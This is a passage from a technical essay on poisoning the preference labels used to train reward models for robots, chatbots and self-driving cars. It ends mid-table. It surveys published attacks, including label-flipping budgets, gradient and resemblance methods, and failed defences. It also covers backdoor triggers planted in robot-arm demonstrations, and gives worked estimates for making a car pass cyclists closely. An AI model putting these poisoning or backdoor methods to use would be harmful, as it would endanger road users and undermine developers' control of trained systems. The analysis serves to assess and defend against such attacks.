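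That result is weaker evidence than it looks. On the first data set, scores in An and colleagues' own comparison range from −2 to 76 depending on the algorithm, with the same labels. Algorithms that learn only from stored recordings can also succeed with a reward that makes no sense. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports good and safe policies on many benchmark data sets from rewards that were zero everywhere or had the wrong sign. Such algorithms avoid actions that the recordings don't cover, so staying close to the recordings may be enough if they mostly show competent behaviour, and the pen recordings include human demonstrations. A better test would be to shuffle or reverse the pen labels, train again with the same algorithm, and see whether the score falls.

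Other tasks provide better evidence that these raters were using a standard of their own. Kim, Park and colleagues compared the raters' labels with the built-in rewards for robots that walk, navigate a maze or move objects, and found a lot of disagreement on all of them, which they blamed on the rewards. In one maze example, the built-in reward was higher for a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the human preferred the one still on its feet. For a hopping robot, the written instructions told raters to mark down an unsteady landing even if the robot had travelled further. The paper gives no instructions for the pen task, so the same explanation is only plausible there.

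Some of the labels could still be mistakes. For the hopping robot, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* found a cluster of clips that raters had preferred but that earned little built-in reward and looked unlike most other preferred clips. But a rater can correctly prefer a poor clip if the other clip in the pair is worse.

Raters can even contradict a reward they fully agree with. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. One clip ends just before a bad crash, so the car hasn't lost any reward yet. In the other, a crash looks likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the car loses 1 point for a scrape and 100 for a crash. Adding up the reward inside each clip gives 0 for the car about to crash and −1 for the car that escaped, though most people would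 presumably prefer the escape.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving from the same starting point. When each action has a predictable result, it is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the largest total reward still achievable from a state. The car about to crash started out safe, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The car that escaped could do no better than a scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. A rater who prefers the escape has applied the reward correctly, but a check that only adds up the reward inside the clips would count the label as an error. In tests with people in a simple simulated world, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that regret predicted choices better than summed reward did, and also led to better policies.

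Instructions can change the standard raters use. In experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training raters or showing them extra information shifted their judgements towards regret or summed reward. Whoever writes the rater guidelines therefore also belongs in the threat model, since one edited paragraph could change thousands of labels given in good faith.

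Because experts labelled the pen data, it seems more likely that they used a different standard than that they were careless, but a hundred pairs aren't enough to tell. The experts could label the same pairs again. If they mostly repeated their answers, they were following some standard, and if they repeated only about half, they were guessing.

### Labelling failures in driving data

Public reports of bad labels in the vehicle industry mostly concern *perception labels*, which mark where the cars, pedestrians and cyclists are in an image. Sophos' *Self driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians cyclists* reports that a public driving data set from Udacity, an online education company, lacked labels for some pedestrians and cyclists. Udacity replied that it had made the data purely for teaching, that the project had been inactive for three years, and that it had never promised complete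 labels. The risk was that someone would download the data and use it for something other than teaching.

Errors also occur in the data sets that researchers use to rank detection systems. *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* points out that wrong labels in the test data lead to wrong verdicts on the systems being tested. A system that correctly finds a cyclist can lose points because an annotator missed them. The paper also examines how different labelling criteria affect the results, so even drawing boxes around objects depends partly on the standard the annotators follow. Anyone can still spot the missing cyclist by looking at the picture, but there is no comparable way to check a preference label.

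A Reuters investigation found that people who label data for Tesla's driving system don't trust the technology, according to a summary in Self Driving Cars 360's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. This account is second-hand, and distrust of the technology doesn't show that anyone labelled badly.

These accounts show that ordinary quality failures get into driving data, though none describes fraud or sabotage and none involves preference labels. Similar failures are therefore likely in preference data, but the accounts don't show how common they are there.

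### No confirmed attack on a deployed machine

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of deliberate preference poisoning in a deployed robot or vehicle, though incident reports and court files could contain one that researchers haven't noticed. Wu and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, as did Entezami and Naseh.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an outsider would have trouble recognising one. Suppose a car starts passing cyclists too closely. Poisoned labels could cause that, but so could lenient raters, a misleading camera angle or a chance pattern in the recordings. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the original labels, the identity of each rater, and a record of which labels went into which software version. Waymo doesn't even disclose whether it trains its driving system on preference labels.

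Even with full access to the labels, an investigator would have difficulty proving that someone had corrupted them on purpose. Suppose 80% of people prefer a wide pass to a close one, and ten people judge each scene. By chance alone, the close pass will get at least six of the ten votes in about 0.6% of scenes, or about 32 in a set of 5,000. A poisoned scene would look just like these. Fresh raters could judge the scenes again and show which labels were unusual, but their answers wouldn't explain why the old ones were different. A tired rater who keeps clicking the left-hand clip and a bribed one who favours close passes can both leave the same wrong label on a given pair. Proving intent would probably take evidence from outside the data, such as payments, messages or login records.

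## How few false labels it takes to change a reward

A developer can estimate in advance how much a given number of false labels could change a reward, although it is hard to prove afterwards that someone corrupted the labels. Wu and colleagues provide the most useful measurements, because they attacked reward models for simulated robots as well as for chatbots. In their most vulnerable robot task, flipping about 12 of 1,250 labels moved the best clip of a hopping robot nearly to the bottom of the ranking. Other goals required far more flips. In two other tasks, ten times as many flips raised the worst clip only to about the middle.

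### What the attacker wants

The attacker picks a target trajectory, such as a close pass of a cyclist, and tries to make the reward model score it above as many others as possible. Write c for the target, D for the honest labels, D′ for the altered ones and B for the attack budget. The attacker's problem is to choose D′ so as to

maximise the share of other trajectories x for which R′(c) ≥ R′(x),

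where R′ is the reward model with the lowest loss on D′, and D′ differs from D in at most B labels.

Wu and colleagues call this *promotion*. In *demotion*, the attacker makes the same share as small as possible.

The attack is difficult because the developer fits R′ after the labels are flipped, so the attacker has to predict how each flip will change the fit. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 12 labels out of 1,250. The attacker also doesn't know which trajectories the target will compete with after training. Wu and colleagues use the clips in the training data as a stand-in for these trajectories, and prove that this works if there are enough clips.

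They try two families of attack. In the gradient-based family, the attacker treats each label as a number that can vary continuously between 0 and 1, then uses calculus to estimate how a small change in each label would alter the target's score, relative to the average score, after the developer retrains. The attacker doesn't know the random numbers the developer's network will start from, so they average this estimate over several networks. They then flip the B labels with the largest estimated effect.

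The other family of attacks needs almost no mathematics. To promote a target, the attacker finds pairs in which the losing clip resembles it and labels that clip the winner. To demote a target, the attacker flips the labels on pairs in which the winning clip resembles it. A bribed rater told to prefer anything that looks like a given example could do roughly this by eye.

### Results for simulated robots

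The locomotion tests used three standard tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker has two legs, and Reacher is an arm that has to touch a target. For each task, Wu and colleagues collected 1,250 pairs of 30-step clips of the robot moving at random. They used the simulator's built-in reward, rather than human judgment, to label the better clip in each pair. They then trained a small neural network to learn the reward from these labels and averaged the results over five independent runs.

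They chose the hardest targets. The clip to promote was the one that the model trained on uncorrupted labels scored lowest, and the clip to demote was the one it scored highest.

| Task | Aim | Labels flipped | Share of other clips the target beat (promotion) or lost to (demotion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Promote the worst clip | 5%, about 62 | Over 60% |
| Hopper | Promote the worst clip | 10%, or 125 | About 90% |
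| Reacher and Walker | Promote the worst clip | 10%, or 125 | Just over 50% |
| Hopper | Demote the best clip | 1%, about 12 | Nearly 100% |

A figure of 50% in the last column means that the worst clip in the data now ranks above half of the others. An attacker who only wanted a mediocre trajectory to win would probably need to flip fewer labels.

Keeping the network's design secret gave little protection, because attacks designed on a smaller substitute network worked about as well as attacks designed on the real one. Success also fell only slowly as the attacker saw less of the data. The gradient-based attack was the best at promotion in all three tasks, but with budgets of 1% to 5% the resemblance method did about as well. The resemblance method was also the one that demoted the Hopper clip with 12 flips.

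Robots that learn from camera images are more like cars. Wu and colleagues tested attacks on three Atari video games, where the reward model's only input is the screen image. The best attack reached nearly 50% with 5% of the labels falsified, and the resemblance method did as well as the gradient-based one.

All of these figures describe how a reward model ranked a chosen clip. Wu and colleagues didn't train a robot with the corrupted locomotion rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that any robot would have moved differently. The clips were also very short, and the "best" Hopper clip was only the best that random movement had produced.

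### Why a chatbot needed only 0.3%

The same methods were far more effective on a language model. Wu and colleagues used about 30,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared for harmfulness. Flipping 0.3% of the labels gave complete success at both promotion and demotion, but they did only one run because of the cost of training.

They attribute the difference to repetition. The chatbot data contain a limited set of prompts and answers, so the same answer appears in many pairs. An attacker can reverse most of the evidence about a target answer by flipping the labels on pairs that contain it or something very close to it. Two clips of a robot moving at random are rarely that similar, so the labels on neighbouring clips still counteract the attack.

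The gap also looks smaller in labels than in percentages. If all 30,000 pairs went into training, 0.3% is about 90 flips, which is fewer than the 125 that promoted the worst Hopper clip but more than the 12 that demoted the best one. The attacker's effort depends on the number of labels to be flipped, however large the data set is. Adding 100,000 comparisons of motorway driving would make false labels about passing cyclists a tiny percentage of the data, but would do little to counteract them.

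For a driving data set, the developer should therefore check how many labels bear on the manoeuvre in question. A rare manoeuvre helps the attacker because there is little evidence about it. Heavy repetition also helps if flipping a few recurring items removes the evidence.

The share of labels an attacker could likely corrupt depends on how many people did the labelling. Wu and colleagues report that only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the open chatbot data set, so four malicious annotators could have corrupted nearly 6% of it. If the 70 shared the work equally, each supplied 1.4% of the pairs, almost five times the 0.3% used in the attack.

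### Why test accuracy hardly moves

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on pairs left out of its training. That accuracy fell only a little in the locomotion tests, particularly with budgets of 1% to 5%, and minimally in the chatbot test. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten percentage points needn't arouse suspicion, because people disagree about preferences.

An attacker can more easily hide errors that are confined to a rare situation, because they have little effect on overall test accuracy. If 2% of the test pairs involve passing a cyclist, a reward model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most two percentage points of accuracy. A developer would see similar changes from ordinary retraining.

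Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in language models in *SAFER*, training reward models on about 102,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable features to find the pairs that taught safety most strongly, then flipped 1% of the labels, chosen from those pairs. In the smaller of their two models, accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 79.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell only from 89.4% to 89.1%. In the larger model, safety accuracy fell from 94.9% to 84.2% and chat accuracy rose slightly. Flipping a random 1% of the labels changed safety accuracy by less than half a point in both models.

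A developer who measured safety separately would have caught this, provided honest raters had labelled the safety test. If the same corrupted raters label both the training and test pairs, the reward model can score well even on the manoeuvre they attacked.

Accuracy can also stay the same when a reward is damaged, because it depends only on which of two clips scores higher. In the cyclist example, two flipped labels were enough to make the car squeeze past, but accuracy would not have changed because the wide pass still scored higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) swapped labels at random in chatbot reward models and measured both accuracy and the average score gap between the better and worse answers. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The gap had halved by the time 16% of labels were wrong in a small model and 33% in a larger one.

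Raters may not notice either. In another experiment in the same paper, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then had to justify their choices, but in 200 cases the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the swaps. People might do better with video of a near miss than with text, but a developer shouldn't assume raters would recognise a tampered record of their own judgements.

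### Four defences

Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences, all designed for other kinds of machine learning:

- Spectral outlier detection removes training items whose internal representation in the network looks statistically unusual.
- Meta-Sift tries to sift out a clean subset of the data and trains only on that.
- The loss filter trains once, removes the labels that fit worst, and trains again.
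- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, so that no single one has much influence, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

In the locomotion tasks, spectral detection and the loss filter mostly made no significant difference. ALIBI helped considerably in Hopper and Walker but not in Reacher, and with 10% of labels flipped the attacks still worked fairly well against every defence. Results for the video games were similar. ALIBI did best on a set of product recommendations, where it cut the success rate of attacks that flipped 10% of labels from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion. On the chatbot data, the three defences that Wu and colleagues could run had no significant effect on the best attacks, even with 0.3% of labels flipped. Meta-Sift required too much computation to try at that scale.

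The cyclist example suggests why removing badly fitting labels can fail. Suppose an attacker has flipped four of the eight votes for the wide pass, so the close pass leads six to four and the fitted probability of preferring it is 0.6. Each vote for the close pass now adds 0.51 to the loss, and each vote for the wide pass adds 0.92. Wu and colleagues' filter removes one and a half times as many labels as the attacker flipped, starting with those that have the highest loss. Here it would remove six labels, first the four remaining votes for the wide pass and then two for the close pass. The second round of training would use only the four votes left, all for the close pass.

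A real network might resist this better, because it could have learned from thousands of other labels that clearance is good, which would make the flipped labels stand out. But if most of the labels for a particular manoeuvre are false, the honest ones will be the outliers there.

### Cheaper attacks in 2026

Newer work makes the choice of labels more exact. All of it uses text, so what it implies for robots is an inference.

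Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study direct preference optimisation for a simple kind of policy, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each option is. In that case the effect of a flip is surprisingly easy to calculate. Suppose the current fit gives an honest label a probability of p. The label pushes the weights towards the preferred option with strength 1 − p. The flipped label would push them the other way with strength p. The difference is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever p is, so every flip shifts the push on the weights by a fixed amount:

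shift from one flip = β × (features of the preferred option − features of the other)

The attacker can calculate all these shifts before training starts, then look for a small set of pairs whose shifts add up to the desired change. In a test with 50 pairs and a known solution of seven flips, both of Yang and colleagues' search methods found exactly those seven flips, and one method took well under a millisecond.

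The same formula gives the defender a lower limit on the number of flips an attacker needs. At the attacker's target policy, the honest labels still push the weights back with total strength G, and the flips have to cancel that push. If the features are scaled so that no option's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip contributes at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no attack of a given size can reach the target. In the large neural networks that drive cars, the effect of a flip changes during training, so neither result applies directly.

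An attacker can also reduce the number of flips by exploiting redundancy in the data. A reward model responds only to certain combinations of the labels, and if there are many more labels than adjustable weights, many different sets of flips lead to the same reward. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses standard optimisation software to search for an equivalent of an existing attack that needs fewer flips. The original attack flipped 5% of labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. The method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on about 74,000 pairs, depending on the model, and 20% to 30% fewer on about 161,000 pairs. It did not reduce the number of flips on a set of 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than there were training pairs.

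Flipping fewer labels sometimes weakened the attack. With one model and the largest data set, the original attack made answers 55% longer, while the version with 30% fewer flips made them 27% longer.

By this reasoning, changing a driving reward with seven hand-picked features would take relatively few false labels, because even a few dozen comparisons outnumber its weights. On the product recommendations, however, Wu and colleagues found that an attack had to flip 10% of the labels to succeed completely against a simple linear reward model, but only 5% against a neural network. The results don't strictly conflict, because Kusaka and colleagues count the flips needed to reproduce a whole reward function, while Wu and colleagues count those needed to move one item. But they leave it unclear whether a simpler reward model is safer.

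The number of false labels needed also depends heavily on how much the attacker wants to change. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) gave the attacker the goal of reversing everything that preference training had taught the policy. They flipped 30% of 160,000 labels and measured how far the resulting policy's choices differed from those of a policy trained on clean labels, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Random flips produced a difference of 0.041, while targeted flips produced 0.289, about seven times as much.

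A correction designed for random errors, set to an error rate of 30%, reduced the damage from random flips to 0.010. But it increased the damage from the targeted attack to 1.079, nearly four times the damage without the correction. A developer who uses such a correction on the assumption that all bad labels are accidents can therefore make a deliberate attack worse.

In further tests on three data sets, flipping a smaller share of the labels, 5%, achieved only about a third of the change needed for a full reversal. A few false labels can move one item far up or down the ranking, but reversing a policy's overall preferences requires falsifying a large share of the data.

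### An estimate for 479 rated frames

A developer can combine these points to make a rough estimate for a real data set, such as the 479 rated frames from Waymo's *WOD-E2E* that supplied the driving scores for Poutine's last training stage. The estimate below is arithmetic, and nobody has run the attack.

The frames fall into 11 scenario types. If the types were equal in size, each would contain about 44 frames. An attacker who can falsify 1% of the frames can change about five, and gains most by choosing all five from one type. The last column shows the same attacks on a rarer type with 20 frames.

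| Share of all frames falsified | Frames | Share of an average type (44 frames) | Share of a rare type (20 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 11% | 25% |
| 2% | 10 | 23% | 50% |
| 5% | 24 | 55% | All of it |

Whether flipping 11% of the labels for one type matters depends on how strongly the honest labels agree. Suppose a team turned each frame into one comparison and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model, and that 35 of the 44 cyclist comparisons favoured the wide pass. The reward gap would be ln(35/9) = 1.36. Five flips would make the count 30 to 14 and reduce the gap to 0.76. The wide pass would still score higher on clearance alone, but the 0.8 penalty for waiting for an oncoming van in the earlier example would now outweigh that advantage, and the car would squeeze through. The 0.8 is illustrative, and with a penalty of 0.5 the car would still wait.

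Reversing the preference would take 14 flips, which is 3% of all 479 labels. For a type with 20 frames and the same level of agreement, it would take seven, or 1.5%. In general, if a share s of the n relevant labels favours the safe option, the attacker needs slightly more than n × (s − ½) flips, regardless of the size of the whole data set.

The estimate leaves out a good deal, including how a neural network shares what it learns between types. Honest labels about pedestrians might partly offset false ones about cyclists, or the false ones might also distort the reward for pedestrians. Poutine takes its reward straight from the ratings, so only the other frames could counteract a frame with a falsified rating.

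The budget also depends on the number of raters, which is unpublished. If ten people shared the work equally, each rated about 48 frames, more than the average scenario type contains.

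## When a corrupted reward produces dangerous behaviour

In the Hopper experiment, flipping 12 labels changed how a reward model ranked clips, but it didn't change how any robot moved. A wrong reward becomes dangerous only when a policy trained on it acts. Policy training can greatly magnify a small error in the reward or almost suppress it, depending on how strongly the training keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour.

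### How a small advantage becomes a habit

Suppose a car passes cyclists too closely 5% of the time before preference training, and passes wide the other 95%. Training then maximises reward minus a penalty of strength β = 0.04 for leaving this starting behaviour. A corrupted reward scores the close pass higher than the wide one by Δ, the false advantage. (All these numbers are illustrative.) If p is the share of close passes after training, training looks for the p that maximises

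p × Δ − β × [p ln(p / 0.05) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.95)]

The first term is the extra reward from passing closely. The bracket measures how far the policy has moved from its start, and is zero while p is still 0.05. At the maximum the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = (0.05 / 0.95) × exp(Δ / β)

Under the exponential formula behind direct preference optimisation, applied to two options, the false advantage Δ multiplies the odds of a close pass by exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 0.05 the factor is exp(1.25) = 3.49, so the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.184 and the rate of close passes rises from 5% to about 16%. With Δ = 0.2 the factor is exp(5) = 148, and the rate reaches about 89%.

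The second column below gives the share of votes for the close pass that would produce each advantage in a Bradley–Terry fit.

| False advantage Δ | Votes for the close pass | Odds multiplied by | Close passes per 100 cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 3.5 | 16 |
| 0.12 | 53% | 20 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 148 | 89 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 25,000 | 99.9 |

With a penalty this weak, training turns a nearly even split of opinion into behaviour that hardly varies. The last row matches the earlier example in which flipping four of ten labels left the close pass ahead by six votes to four.

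A stronger penalty helps. With β = 0.4, an advantage of 0.2 raises the rate of close passes only to 8%. But the penalty limits good corrections as much as bad ones. If honest labels gave the wide pass an advantage of 0.2, training with β = 0.04 would cut close passes to about 1 in 2,800, while β = 0.4 would cut them only to 3%. With no penalty, the best policy always takes the higher-scoring option, so an advantage of 0.001 for the close pass would make every pass a close one.

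This simplified calculation assumes that training finds the best possible policy, but real training often stops short of it. It also treats the pass as one choice between two options, whereas a real car makes many small choices whose rewards add up. For example, a false advantage of 0.02 at each of ten steps comes to 0.2 over the manoeuvre.

The car's starting behaviour also matters. If it never passes closely, the formula multiplies zero and the rate stays at zero. If it passes closely once in a million passes, an advantage of 0.2 raises the rate to about 1 in 6,700, and an advantage of 0.55 raises it to about half. The rarity of a dangerous habit therefore offers some protection, but less than the starting rate suggests.

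Repeated training weakens that protection. If a developer trains in rounds, starting each round from the previous round's policy, and the false advantage persists, every round multiplies the odds again. Four rounds at 0.05 end at the same 89% as one round at 0.2.

The formula gives how often the policy chooses a close pass. It doesn't estimate injuries, which also depend on, for example, whether a safety filter blocks the manoeuvre or the cyclist swerves.

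### How many false comparisons enforce a policy

An attacker can also run the formula backwards, from the behaviour they want to the reward that produces it. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the reward

β × ln(target probability / starting probability)

leads training to the target policy, including in tasks with many steps. For a target of 89% close passes, this gives the close pass an advantage of 0.04 × [ln(0.89/0.05) − ln(0.11/0.95)] = 0.20, as expected.

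They then ask how many false comparisons it takes to produce such a reward. They assume that the attacker knows the whole task and can find a pair of trajectories that differ in any way the attacker chooses. The attacker adds invented comparisons to n honest ones instead of flipping existing labels. Both the reward and the policy depend on weighted sums of fixed features.

Each false comparison has a limited effect on the fitted reward. If the target reward puts the two trajectories x apart, the comparison pushes the fit towards that reward with strength x / (1 + eˣ). The push is weak when the gap is tiny, because the pair carries little information, and when the gap is huge, because the fit already predicts the label. It peaks at 0.278, when the gap is 1.28 and the target reward predicts the label with 78% probability. An attacker therefore has the most effect by submitting many copies of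 one such pair.

For a system with a separate reward model and a penalty for leaving the starting policy, the false comparisons have to overcome the honest ones and a second penalty, of strength λ, on large reward weights. Write w for the length of the target reward's weight vector. For a single decision, an attacker never needs more than

(λw² + 2nw) / 0.278

false comparisons, rounded up. In tasks with many steps the honest term can be much larger.

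For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit. Write d for the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the starting policy. If the attacker has to hit the target almost exactly, they need at least about

λd² / 0.278 − n

The cyclist example shows how useful these limits are. Suppose a single feature is 1 for a close pass and 0 for a wide one, and λ = 1. An advantage of 0.2 then gives w = 0.2 and d = 0.2/0.04 = 5.

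| Honest comparisons | Reward model: false comparisons that always suffice | DPO: false comparisons needed at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 50 | 72 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1,437 | No useful limit (the formula is negative) |

With no honest data, DPO is clearly harder to attack. With 50 honest comparisons, the ranges overlap, so either method could be easier to attack. With 1,000, the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

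Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible, relative to reward-model training, as the target moves further from the starting policy. That follows from their formulas, but much of the effect comes from the penalty λ, which DPO applies to the policy's weights. In the cyclist example, those weights are 25 times as large as the reward's weights, so the squared penalty is 625 times as large. The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues published has no such term, and setting λ to zero removes the lower limit, so this result isn't a good reason to choose DPO as a security measure.

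Nika and colleagues prove that, for reward models, an attacker can succeed with a number of false comparisons roughly proportional to the amount of honest data. Yang and colleagues, in their first paper on flipping labels, say the result shows that an attacker needs that many, but the proof doesn't rule out success with fewer. The work by Nika and colleagues is purely mathematical, and its DPO part covers only single decisions, so applying that part to driving means treating a whole trajectory as one choice.

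For flipped labels, Yang and colleagues prove when an attack on a simple DPO policy must fail. Suppose that reaching the attacker's target takes a total push of G on the policy's weights, that the strongest single flip supplies B, and that μ measures how closely the two most similar flips align, from 0 to 1. No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

G² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

When G = 10B, the formula rules out attacks with fewer than 100 flips if all the flips push at right angles to one another, but only attacks with fewer than 10 if some push in exactly the same direction. This fits the finding that repetitive data made the chatbot reward model easier to attack.

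They also retrained a policy after the seven flips in their 50-pair test. The retrained policy was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the attacker's target.

### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

In an older line of theory, the attacker changes the reward itself instead of the labels. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who sits between the task and the learner and can change each reward by at most c. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state.

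Let g be the smallest gap in long-run value between the best and second-best action in any state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If c is below (1 − γ)g/2, the learner eventually finds the right policy whatever the attacker does. Let h be the largest amount by which another action's long-run value exceeds that of the action the attacker wants, in the states the attacker cares about. If c is above (1 + γ)h/2, the attacker can make the learner choose the action the attacker wants in those states in all but a finite number of rounds. With γ = 0.9 and both gaps equal to 1, the attack fails if c is below 0.05 and can succeed if c is above 0.95.

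Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards so that good actions score higher than bad ones by a large margin, and the theory supports this. Each flipped label narrows that margin.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an exact test of whether a task can be attacked with little average change to the rewards. The test applies to a *linear Markov decision process*, a task with a fixed number of steps per episode in which both the reward and the chances of moving to each next state are linear in a known set of features. The attacker watches every step of training and can replace the reward the learner receives. An attack succeeds if the learner follows the attacker's policy in nearly all episodes and the total size of the reward changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

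The test looks for an altered reward that makes the attacker's policy best by the largest possible margin ε. In every state that policy visits, the altered reward has to satisfy two conditions:

value(target action) ≥ value(any other action) + ε

altered reward(target action) = original reward(target action)

Here "value" means the total altered reward from that step onward. A further condition limits the size of the reward weights. If the largest achievable margin, ε\*, is above zero, a low-effort attack exists. Otherwise, the task is *intrinsically robust*, meaning that at least one standard learning algorithm will resist every such attack without special defences.

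The second condition keeps the total corruption small. The attacker intervenes only to penalise departures from the target behaviour, and these become rare as the learner adopts it.

Whether this is possible depends on the features. Suppose each episode has one decision, and the reward is a weight of 0.8 times a clearance score. The close pass has a clearance score of 0.5 and a reward of 0.40, and the wide pass has a score of 0.8 and a reward of 0.64. An attacker who wants close passes has to keep their reward at 0.40, which fixes the weight at 0.8 and therefore the wide pass's reward at 0.64. The close pass's margin over the wide one is 0.40 − 0.64 = −0.24, so the task is intrinsically robust.

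Adding a feature for crossing the centre line makes the task attackable, because the attacker can then penalise the wide pass separately. The feature is 0.6 for the wide pass and 0 for the close one, and its original weight is zero. If the attacker changes that weight to −1, the reward for the wide pass falls to 0.04 and the reward for the close pass stays at 0.40.

An "intrinsically robust" task can still be open to preference poisoning, so someone approving a preference-trained car shouldn't rely on that property. A person who flips labels before training faces no penalty for each altered reward, so they don't have to leave the close pass at 0.40. In the one-feature example, enough false labels could turn the weight from 0.8 to −0.8. The rewards would then become −0.40 for the close pass and −0.64 for the alternative, so the close pass would score higher.

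The test suits a different threat, such as a compromised simulator that feeds false rewards to the learner. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried it on three standard simulated tasks, after training a neural network to find features that made each one approximately linear. The attacker tried to make Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, run backwards, to send a car up the wrong hill, and to hold a pendulum out sideways. The attacks achieved these goals in 97% to 100% of cases in versions that the test classed as attackable, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases in versions it classed as robust.

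The same task could fall into either class because the learned features differed from run to run. The result therefore applies to a task as represented by one set of learned features, and the paper acknowledges that it may not hold for the original, non-linear task. These conditions are very different from those of cars that drive from camera images.

### Poisoned preferences in robot control

*Data Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Robot Control Tasks* (Zhou, Gao and Qi, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole chain from labels to behaviour. They designed two attacks in which a malicious annotator corrupts human feedback data, and ran them in three offline robot control environments, where a policy learns only from stored recordings. They conclude that preference-based training is vulnerable in robot control as well as in language models. The abstract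 gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

In the *Survival Instinct* experiments, offline learning algorithms sometimes behaved well even with a nonsensical reward. An attack that works offline has to overcome that tendency, so the same false labels might do more damage to a policy that is free to explore.

Accidents show more clearly than attacks how a wrong reward can lead to a wrong action. The simulated feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head because its learned reward favoured that. Nobody had tampered with the labels, but the policy would have had the same incentive if tampering had produced the same reward.

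### Poisoned demonstrations on real arms

Physical robots have been attacked through a different kind of data. Many vision-language-action models learn by copying demonstrations, which are recordings of the correct actions for a task. An attacker who adds false demonstrations can plant a *backdoor*, so that the robot works normally until it encounters a trigger the attacker chose, and then does something else.

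In *AttackVLA* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations, adding a trigger and replacing the correct movements with those of another task. The trigger was an object in view combined with the word "magic" in the instruction. In simulation, the robot carried out the attacker's whole sequence in 75% of triggered trials with one model, OpenVLA, and in 52% and 48% with two others. These figures are averages across sets of tasks, whose individual rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

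The attack was repeated on a real Franka arm with seven joints. The visual trigger was a blue cube, and the attacker wanted the arm to put a piece of fried chicken on a plate or in a rubbish bin, regardless of what the user had asked for. The arm did so in 50% of triggered trials. Without the trigger, the poisoned models completed their ordinary task 60% of the time.

A trigger doesn't have to be visible. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slight change in the robot arm's starting joint angles, which a maintenance technician could set during calibration. They had 100 recordings for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg, and reversed every movement in the 10% they poisoned.

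On a low-cost six-joint arm, the robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials when it started from the altered position, depending on the task and the model. These figures include some failures that the trigger didn't cause. On the pick-and-place task, for example, one poisoned model failed in 98% of trials with the trigger and 21% without it. Earlier attacks, which rely on visible triggers, caused failure in 36% to 76% of trials on the same arm, probably because lighting and viewpoint change how an object looks.

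The false data was more effective when it was consistent. When Guo and colleagues replaced the reversed movements with random ones, one model's triggered failures on the pick-and-place task fell from 91% to 76%, and its normal performance got worse.

By late 2026, attackers needed an even smaller share of false demonstrations. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the data for a simulated robot arm. The arm followed the attacker's target in 86.4% of triggered trials and still succeeded in 95.2% of ordinary ones. But this attacker also controlled how the model trained on clean and poisoned data, so someone who could only add false files to a data set might succeed less often.

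None of these percentages applies directly to preference labels. A demonstration specifies an action at every step, while a comparison only ranks two whole trajectories, so corrupting one per cent of the demonstrations is a much larger intervention than corrupting one per cent of the labels. The attacker also edits the recordings to insert a trigger, which a rater can't do. To get a similar effect, a rater would have to label falsely whenever something already in the recordings appears, such as cyclists at dusk. These models also copy actions directly, without a reward model in which honest labels could outweigh false ones.

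The experiments are more directly relevant where operators' corrections serve as training examples, as they do in Physical Intelligence's robots. They might also be relevant to takeovers in cars, though these three studies tested only robot arms. The "attacks" resulted in misplaced food and unopened drawers rather than injuries.

### What has evidence behind it

The table separates the steps between a false label and a physical movement. "Proved" means shown mathematically under the simplified conditions described above.

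| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
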